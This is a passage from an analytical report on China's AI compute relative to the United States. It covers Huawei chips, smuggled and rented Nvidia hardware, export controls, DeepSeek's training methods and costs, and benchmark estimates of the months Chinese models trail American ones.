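So only about one in six chips has Chinese high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its production of this memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if CXMT were its only source of high-bandwidth memory. Under very optimistic assumptions, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

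Chinese chips are also somewhat further behind than the "about three years" *AI 2027* supposed, though the prediction is close enough to count as held. Epoch AI puts the current gap at four years and expects it to remain three to four years through 2030. The faster version of the Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, although its memory is about as fast. Tom's Hardware puts the gap at five to ten years, which is hard to reconcile with these specifications.

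Aschenbrenner's estimate of the cost penalty has also held up fairly well. He estimated that the 910B delivered two to three times less arithmetic per dollar than Nvidia's chips. At an assumed price of $20,000, the Ascend 950 delivers about 3.4 times less than Nvidia's B300, though the two offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Chinese buyers can't make up for the penalty by spending more if too few chips are available.

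Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips through its fastest network, Huawei's current one joins 384, and Huawei plans to ship one with 8,192 in late 2026. In the largest system, data between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on software, and Huawei's is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

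Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, puts that at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's figures imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly three times the world average that Dean projected for 2025. Cheap, plentiful electricity therefore helps China, because its chips use electricity so inefficiently. Aschenbrenner's claim that China might outbuild the United States concerned clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion later in the decade, so it cannot be checked yet, but so far chips have limited China far more than electricity has.

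### Licensed and smuggled Nvidia chips

Before the H200, China's largest legal purchase was the H20. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them. By processing performance, the usual measure, they are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, and Dean's definition of AI-relevant compute excludes them because their performance is too low. But by memory speed, which matters more when a model is generating its answer, they are equivalent to about 1.75 million H100s. China is therefore in a much better position to run models than to train them, which processing performance alone doesn't show.

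The H200 could have raised the totals quickly, since each one adds a full H100-equivalent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had built about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, when it paused production to wait for Beijing's import approvals. The chips that Beijing let in made little difference, but if the 600,000 chips that were reportedly in Hong Kong in November had all entered the mainland, China's compute would have grown by about a fifth from ChinaTalk's estimate.

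Smugglers have probably supplied about as much compute as legal sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. The low end is fairly solid, since indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Higher estimates depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

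ChinaTalk's lower median of 452,000 shows how much one case can change such guesses. For 2024, ChinaTalk used an outside estimate of 140,000 chips. For 2025, it ran a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times, which gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. When news broke of an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk added the case and the 2025 median rose to 312,000.

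Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also found a pattern of diverted chips in six months of government records. It thinks its count is almost certainly too low because it included only chips that the documents mention explicitly. C4ADS also traced the ownership of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing capacity to Chinese firms, and found possible ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, though renting those chips to Chinese customers would not by itself make them smuggled.

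*AI 2027* correctly predicted that smuggling would be one of China's main sources of chips. Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of legally bought ones, because Nvidia won't service them and a large cluster needs constant repairs.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's table. The estimate of about one million H100-equivalents combines known projects in Southeast Asia with a guess for undiscovered ones. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with Oracle as its partner. All four big American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese companies.

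*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China uses between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of cloud compute. The upper figure is a ceiling, the amount left at American cloud providers after American labs have rented theirs. Those providers hold about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. There is no evidence that Chinese companies rent close to 9 million, but no public record rules it out.

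It is also unclear what Chinese companies can do with these chips. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in sending data overseas makes the chips unsuitable for large training runs. A commenter objected that delay should hardly matter for training, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. The commenter is probably right about delay, because during a training run the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data center. If so, rented Blackwell chips may be among the best training hardware Chinese labs have, and the November 2026 US rule on remote access threatens a more valuable supply than ChinaTalk assumed.

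### From compute to months

A compute gap can be converted into a time gap. Suppose that effective compute grows by *g* orders of magnitude a year in both countries, and that the leader always has *R* times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's current level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of *R*, so:

lag in years = log₁₀(*R*) / *g*

Aschenbrenner's *g* is about 1. In Dean's figures, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year (0.53 orders of magnitude) and algorithms add a threefold gain each year (0.48), so *g* is almost the same. With *g* = 1, a six-month lag gives an *R* of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

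Current estimates of *R* are all higher. The AI Futures Project has used a ratio of five. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says the United States has roughly seven times China's compute, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says nine times. Dividing Epoch AI's 72% by 10% gives 7.2. For ChinaTalk's estimate, the table below assumes that the United States can use all the compute that China doesn't.

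| Estimate | *R* | Implied lag, *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 | 8.4 months |
| ChinaTalk | 6.1 | 9.5 months |
| Freedom Frequency | 7 | 10.1 months |
| Epoch AI | 7.2 | 10.3 months |
| Parrack | 9 | 11.5 months |

Because the formula uses a logarithm, large errors in the chip count change the lag only moderately. ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents gives a lag of 12 months at the low end and 6 months at the high end. The lag also depends on the growth rate. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Using that rate for hardware lowers *g* to about 0.88 and lengthens the lag at Epoch AI's ratio to nearly 12 months.

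These lags are longer than the roughly seven-month gap in the benchmark index that the AI Futures Project used. A seven-month lag corresponds to an *R* of 3.8, so Chinese labs perform as if they had nearly twice the compute that the national shares suggest. The formula also gives a longer lag than *AI 2027* does. If China has 12% of the world's compute and the United States has most of the rest, the formula gives about ten months, but DeepCent trails by six.

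One possible reason is that the formula compares countries, while the lag depends on the best-equipped labs. The AI Futures Project expected a lead of only three to six months despite the fivefold advantage, and noted that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is less than a tenth of the world's total, but about 60% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. If China pooled its chips, it could therefore give one lab more compute than OpenAI had then, which is why the state-run merger matters so much to the plot of *AI 2027*. Parrack treats such pooling as a possible objection to relying on the American compute advantage, if the United States could not do the same.

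The lag also depends on how labs divide their compute between training and serving users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest for serving users. No good figures exist for Chinese labs, but as an illustration, if they used three-quarters for research and training, *R* would in effect shrink by a third and the lag by about two months.

Algorithms can lengthen or shorten the lag. Using the ratio of chips for *R* assumes that both sides get the same amount out of each chip. If American labs had secret methods that made their chips three times as productive, the lag would grow by almost six months, and the tenfold advantage that Aschenbrenner thought possible would add a year. Copying shortens the lag, because a lab that learns from a rival's publications, stolen secrets or model outputs can skip many of the experiments the rival ran. The short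 measured lag suggests that American labs have no large algorithmic lead that Chinese labs can't copy or match.

The formula also assumes that *R* is constant, and it probably isn't. Nvidia will make about 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, so the ratio between the two countries will rise unless China gets many more foreign chips. If China also lost all the capacity it rents abroad, ChinaTalk's figures would give an *R* of about 10 and a lag of 12 months instead of 9.5. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind and lists export controls among the causes. Dean's forecast that China's share will stay at 12% to 13% through 2027 can't be checked yet, but it looks doubtful without large imports or more smuggling.

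### What the controls changed

Huawei's chips are the clearest evidence that the controls hurt China. Its best chip of 2025, the 910C, contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. For the Ascend 950, Huawei depends much more on China's SMIC. It cut the area of each processor from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably because smaller processors are less likely to contain a defect. It also put slower memory in half of its 2026 production. Huawei would have had little reason to make these compromises if it could still buy the foreign parts.

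Chinese companies' behavior supports this. They buy smuggled chips without a warranty and rent computers in other countries, and Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, from 2025, however, a senior Huawei manager claims that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei has an obvious interest in persuading customers of this.

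Epoch AI found that Chinese companies' share of world compute had declined over time, but the decline is weaker evidence of the export controls' effect than it seems. American companies were spending enormous sums on data centers, which would have reduced China's share under any export policy. In 2026 the Chinese government also blocked hundreds of thousands of H200s that the US had approved, so part of the current shortage results from China's own policy.

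Critics of the controls argue that they helped China's chipmakers. Before the controls, Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market for AI compute, according to an Epoch AI analysis. Tom's Hardware later reported a share below 60%, with Chinese makers delivering 1.65 million AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Some analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of the market, according to the same site's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Having more customers also improves Huawei's software, because Chinese labs that have to use its Ascend chips find faults and help fix them.

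The controls very likely sped up this shift, although Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years earlier. But domestic chipmakers can hold a large share of China's market while the country is still short of compute. Buying 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output would have given China more compute than everything Huawei makes that year. The controls would increase China's total compute only if the industry they encouraged produced more than China lost in imports, and on Epoch AI's projections that won't happen this decade.

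Others argue that scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient. Kyle Chan's written testimony to the House committee on China described several methods that save compute: some models activate only part of their network for each piece of text, DeepSeek developed a less compute-intensive way to relate distant parts of a text, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, reduced the memory needed for very long texts. Scarcity is a plausible motive for this work, but American labs also want to cut their costs. American labs can use the methods that Chinese labs publish, and an efficiency gain that both sides share leaves *R* unchanged.

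How much the controls delayed Chinese AI depends on what chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive in China, and cited reports that Chinese companies spent around a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. If both figures are right, American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones. In the lag formula, the higher price accounts for 2.4 months of delay and the lower spending for 7.2 months. If Chinese labs had to rely on Huawei's chips alone, Aschenbrenner's estimate of two to three times less performance per dollar would raise the delay from price to about four to six months.

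If Chinese companies would have spent the same amount without the controls, the controls delayed them by only those 2.4 months. There is some reason to believe this, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and *AI 2027* also attributes the shortage partly to weak government support. But the controls probably caused some of the low spending too. Companies can't buy chips that no one is allowed to sell them, and a lab without enough chips to serve customers earns less. Chinese companies bought 1.5 million H20s and added smuggled and rented chips, which suggests that they wanted more than they could get. So if the 60% estimate is about right, 2.4 months is probably a minimum, and the true delay could be several months longer.

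Unrestricted sales of the H200 in 2026 could have narrowed this down by showing how many chips Chinese companies would buy when Washington allowed it. But Beijing limited imports, so the sales figures reflect how many chips the Chinese government let in, not how many its companies wanted.

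## DeepSeek's models: compute, chips and cost

DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, is the best case for studying what a single lab can do with its chips, which a national chip count doesn't show. It publishes the size of its models and the amount of text it trains them on, and for its V3 model it also published the number of chips and the hours they ran. OpenAI and its American rivals had largely stopped giving such details by 2023.

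DeepSeek became a test of the scenarios because V3 seemed to match the best American chatbots of late 2024 for less than $6 million. That should have been very hard if ability depends on compute as closely as Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo assume. Aschenbrenner wrote six months before V3 came out, so V3 is a fair test of his forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* three months after V3, so their fictional DeepCent, which does "very impressive work with limited compute", may partly describe what DeepSeek had already done.

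### A trading firm with 10,000 chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded and that uses machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer bought Nvidia chips for this work, and in 2021, before Washington restricted exports of the A100, it began building a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money, so the lab started with a large cluster and engineers with years of experience running one.

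DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China, and had spent more than $500 million on chips. DeepSeek was thus well equipped by Chinese standards, but Liang said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

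### How V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers it learns during training. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token because it has a *mixture-of-experts* design. Most of the model consists of many small networks, called experts. At each layer, a router picks eight of 256 experts to process the token, and one more expert processes every token. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge across all its experts but do the arithmetic for only a few.

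Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter afterward. V3's training compute was therefore about:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. It took about 1/300 of the 10²⁷ FLOP behind Agent-0, the fictional OpenBrain's public model in late 2025. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training would have taken 18 times as much compute.

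The drawback is that the experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and back over links that Nvidia had slowed down in the H800. Without countermeasures, DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and wrote software that sends the data for one batch while the chips compute another. It reports that this avoided nearly all of the delay. The 2022 limit on link speed therefore required a good deal of engineering work from DeepSeek but probably added little training time.

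*Multi-head latent attention* mostly saves memory. To generate each token, a model uses two sets of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values, which it stores in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations, this cache fills the chip's memory and takes time to read. V3 instead stores a compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. A standard design with the same dimensions would store 32,768. One chip can therefore serve more users at once, which is valuable in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

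The third saving is *low-precision training*. Most labs then trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory needed. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so one unusually large number can cause all the others to be rounded to just a few of them. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so that a large number affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 loses precision when it sums many 8-bit products, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, and fixed this by moving the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip at regular intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

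By May 2024, at least one Chinese lab, DeepSeek, was already inventing efficient methods and publishing them, including its mixture-of-experts design and latent attention. Yet in *Situational Awareness*, which appeared a month later, Aschenbrenner thought China would probably stay competitive through leaks.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek counted the hours that its H800s ran and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

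| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Post-training is the final stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. All the stages together took about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

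The chip-hours DeepSeek reported are consistent with the size of the model, though some readers suspected that the company had understated its chip use. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the chip-hours of the main training run gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of that with 8-bit numbers, which is good but unremarkable for a large training run.

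The total covers only the successful run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because it counts only chip hours, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on answers from one of its own reasoning models, and the 5,000 chip hours of post-training are probably too few to include making that model. Renting chips is also much cheaper than buying them. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 2,048 H800s alone would cost about $61 million. SemiAnalysis estimates DeepSeek's total chip spending at about 90 times the quoted figure.

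Comparisons with American models often ignore what the cost figures cover. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares $5–6 million for DeepSeek with about $100 million for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published a breakdown for GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two figures cover the same expenses.

### R1 and training on checkable answers

OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model becomes much better at mathematics and programming if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but kept the training method secret. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which also reasons this way, and described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

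DeepSeek started from V3's base model, the version before post-training, and used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The questions had answers a simple program could check, such as math problems or coding tasks with tests. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely.

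This saves compute in two ways. DeepSeek used the group's average score in place of the second large network that is usually trained to estimate how well an attempt is going. It also checked answers with a program, which uses almost no compute, rather than a neural network, which would need retraining when the model learned to exploit its mistakes. DeepSeek needed no human-written solutions for this stage.

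The first version, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek then put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000, or about 147,000 H800 hours, 5% of what V3 took.

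R1 cost little to train but costs more to use because its answers are long. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and chips have to generate every token. A lab that relies on long reasoning therefore needs fewer chips to build a model of a given ability but more chips to serve it.

### From the 2025 updates to V4.1

DeepSeek's 2025 releases kept V3's size. An update in March improved the model's post-training, and V3.1 in August combined quick answers and long reasoning in one model. V3.2, which DeepSeek released as an experiment in September and in full in December, changed how the model uses earlier tokens in long texts. A small component that needs little compute scores those tokens, and the model then uses only the ones with the highest scores.

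V4 came out in the first half of 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion, that can each handle a million tokens at once. V4 merges the stored entries of neighboring tokens (the KV cache), four at a time in some layers and 128 at a time in others, which greatly reduces what it has to store and search. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's compute for each new token and 10% of its KV cache. DeepSeek also stored the experts' weights as 4-bit numbers and changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so that the models learned faster. Training was less smooth than V3's, with repeated jumps in the error. DeepSeek found two remedies but could not fully explain why they worked.

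In September, DeepSeek released a smaller model, which it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Most of the user's text passes through only the first half of the network, which uses 8 billion active parameters, while each token of the answer uses 16 billion. The part of the KV cache that grows with the text needs 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. DeepSeek (2026) announced that the new model beat V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed, and that it would answer requests for V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro was ready.

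The formula used for V3 gives these estimates for the main training of each model:

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion / 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion / 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion / 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

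(V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters in a lookup table, which adds little arithmetic.)

Even V4-Pro took only about half the compute estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. V4-Pro took three times as much as V3, while Aschenbrenner's trend of half an order of magnitude a year would have given about a fivefold increase over the same period. So DeepSeek's largest training runs have grown more slowly than he expected of the leading labs, which is consistent with DeepSeek being unable to buy all the chips it wants.

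The estimates become less complete with each model, because they leave out post-training. The omission made little difference for V3, but for V4.1-Flash DeepSeek expanded reinforcement learning and then trained the final model to imitate more than 40 specialized teacher models, each of which also took compute. Some of V4.1-Flash's apparent efficiency may come from post-training that the formula doesn't count.

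The chips DeepSeek used for V4 are disputed. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The official did not explain how the government got this information. If the claim is right, V4 is better evidence of how well export controls work than of what a lab can do under them.

### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

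DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-known setback. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that it was the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. DeepSeek continued to use Ascend chips to run models, which is easier because users' requests are separate and a broken chip interrupts only a few of them. Training requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and one fault can stop them all. Feng (2026) wrote in June, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, that Chinese chipmakers in general had succeeded at running models but were struggling with training.

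Feng was reporting on an advance in training. The Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained V4-Pro, adjusting all of its parameters (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) appears to describe the same project. The Huawei-led team started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained, and post-training can take a tiny fraction of the compute used in the main training run, as it did for V3. The result shows for the first time that Ascend chips can update a model of this size, but it doesn't show that they could have trained V4 from scratch.

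DeepSeek has adapted its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. It tested one of V4's main techniques for hiding communication delays on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. For some of the model's 4-bit arithmetic, it chose a standard format that many chips support, even though other formats were more accurate in its experiments. On September 30, 2026, it released Ascend versions of its basic software tools. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe this as an exchange between a lab that "cannot buy the compute it needs" and a chipmaker with no leading lab to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

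On December 1, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips for its own customers (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). The company said its daily operations had proved that the chips can serve models "at the highest standards", according to the state-run Global Times (Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026)). DeepSeek has a political reason to praise Chinese chips, but the code is better evidence than the company's statement because it works and anyone can inspect it. The release also weakens Jensen Huang's argument that selling Nvidia chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, since other companies can now use DeepSeek's code for free to serve models on Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's.

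DeepSeek's next model, V5, may be the harder test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper report, based on industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train the model on Ascend chips. If DeepSeek completes the whole run on them, it will have overcome the problem that stopped R2.

### What January 2025 showed about compute

On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. DeepSeek's app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and many investors concluded that labs would need far fewer chips than investors had expected. The technical report with the $5.6 million figure had been public for a month, so the app's popularity and R1's reasoning ability probably moved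 the market more than the cost did.

If those investors were right, a country could reach the frontier with few chips and export controls would achieve little, which would undermine the scenarios. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have been where the normal fall in costs would put a good lab at that time. The figures for V3 allow a rough check. RAND and Aschenbrenner both estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability roughly threefold a year. Over the 21 months between GPT-4's release and V3's, that is a reduction by a factor of 3^1.75, or about 6.8. A model as good as GPT-4 should then have needed about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴.

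V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4, so this comparison puts DeepSeek somewhat ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Counting from then, the trend implies that matching GPT-4 should have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 used about twice that, which could explain some or all of its better performance. With either starting date, V3 looks like very good engineering that is close to the trend.

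Dario Amodei reached the same conclusion in an essay that month. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, many months before V3, and that costs were falling about fourfold a year. In his view, the surprise was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving. Amodei argued in the essay for stricter export controls, but the calculation from V3's published figures doesn't rely on his claims.

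The investors were wrong about chip demand. AI compute sold worldwide kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before its share price fell. Labs used the more efficient methods to build better models and to let them reason for longer, both of which take more chips.

DeepSeek's 2026 models are stronger evidence against the scenarios than V3 was. V4-Pro's main training used about a hundredth of Agent-0's 10²⁷ FLOP. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a hundredfold shortfall should mean a two-year lag, but DeepSeek said V4-Pro was only three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. The real American models may have used much less compute than the fictional Agent-0, since their makers don't publish the figures. DeepSeek may also have made up ground through post-training, or by learning from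 American models' outputs, as its American rivals allege. These factors probably explain much of the discrepancy, but DeepSeek could also be getting more from its chips than the scenarios allow.

DeepSeek still treats compute as a limit. Its report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to having less training compute than the leading closed models, and said DeepSeek planned to use more. V4.1-Flash's results fit that explanation. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matches the best American models on many everyday programming and office tasks but trails them on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. *AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2026 DeepCent would be doing impressive work but be held back by a shortage of compute, and that description has proved accurate for DeepSeek.

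## How many months Chinese models trail American ones

*AI 2027* places DeepCent "about six months behind the best OpenBrain models" in mid-2026. OpenBrain uses new models internally before selling them, so its best models include some that are unreleased. Nearly all published measurements compare released models, so they probably understate the American lead slightly. A six-month lag would also put DeepCent about level with OpenBrain's American rivals, which the scenario places 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain.

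### Measuring a lag

Analysts have to choose a score before they can measure the lag. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it on an Epoch AI index until May 2024, so the lag at GPT-4's level was 14 months.

Two models rarely get the same score, so the lag usually has to be given as a range. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, scores between two OpenAI models on Epoch AI's index. It is better than GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February, and worse than GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March, so it trails by 5.3 months counting from the weaker model and 4.4 months counting from the stronger one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), makes this calculation and also fits a line through each country's record-setting models. The Chinese line runs 6.1 months behind the American one.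 Fitted lines depend less on when individual models happen to be released, but they would be slow to show a real breakthrough.

These figures all measure how long ago American labs first had a model as good as China's current best. A forward-looking lag is the time China will need to match today's best American model. It is a forecast, and it will be longer than the backward-looking lag if the American lead is growing.

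### One score from many tests

No single test works for long. Models soon get nearly everything right, and labs stop reporting the old tests when they move on to harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by pooling dozens of tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability *θ*, and each test has a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*. The predicted score is:

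score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*θ* − *d*)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A test's slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. It can then compare two models that were given different tests, as long as other models were given both.

Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. Models without long reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so at their rate a point corresponds to two months.

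### Estimates up to June 2026

For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The "seven-month lead" that McGuire and colleagues credit partly to export controls matches this average and probably comes from it. But the average includes the long period before a Chinese model matched GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to the gap in any particular month. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, and the gap was about eight months.

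The US government runs its own tests through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later, it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but said it was still behind the leading American models.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind American models. CAISI used a method similar to Epoch AI's on 16 benchmarks, some of them unpublished, and found that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4-Pro appeared to match American models that were two months old.

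The official estimate closest to the scenario's date is for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, on December 11, 2025. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to check that it was running V4-Pro properly. CAISI may have a stake in finding American models ahead, because it is an American agency and part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. Epoch AI has no such stake and gets similar numbers.

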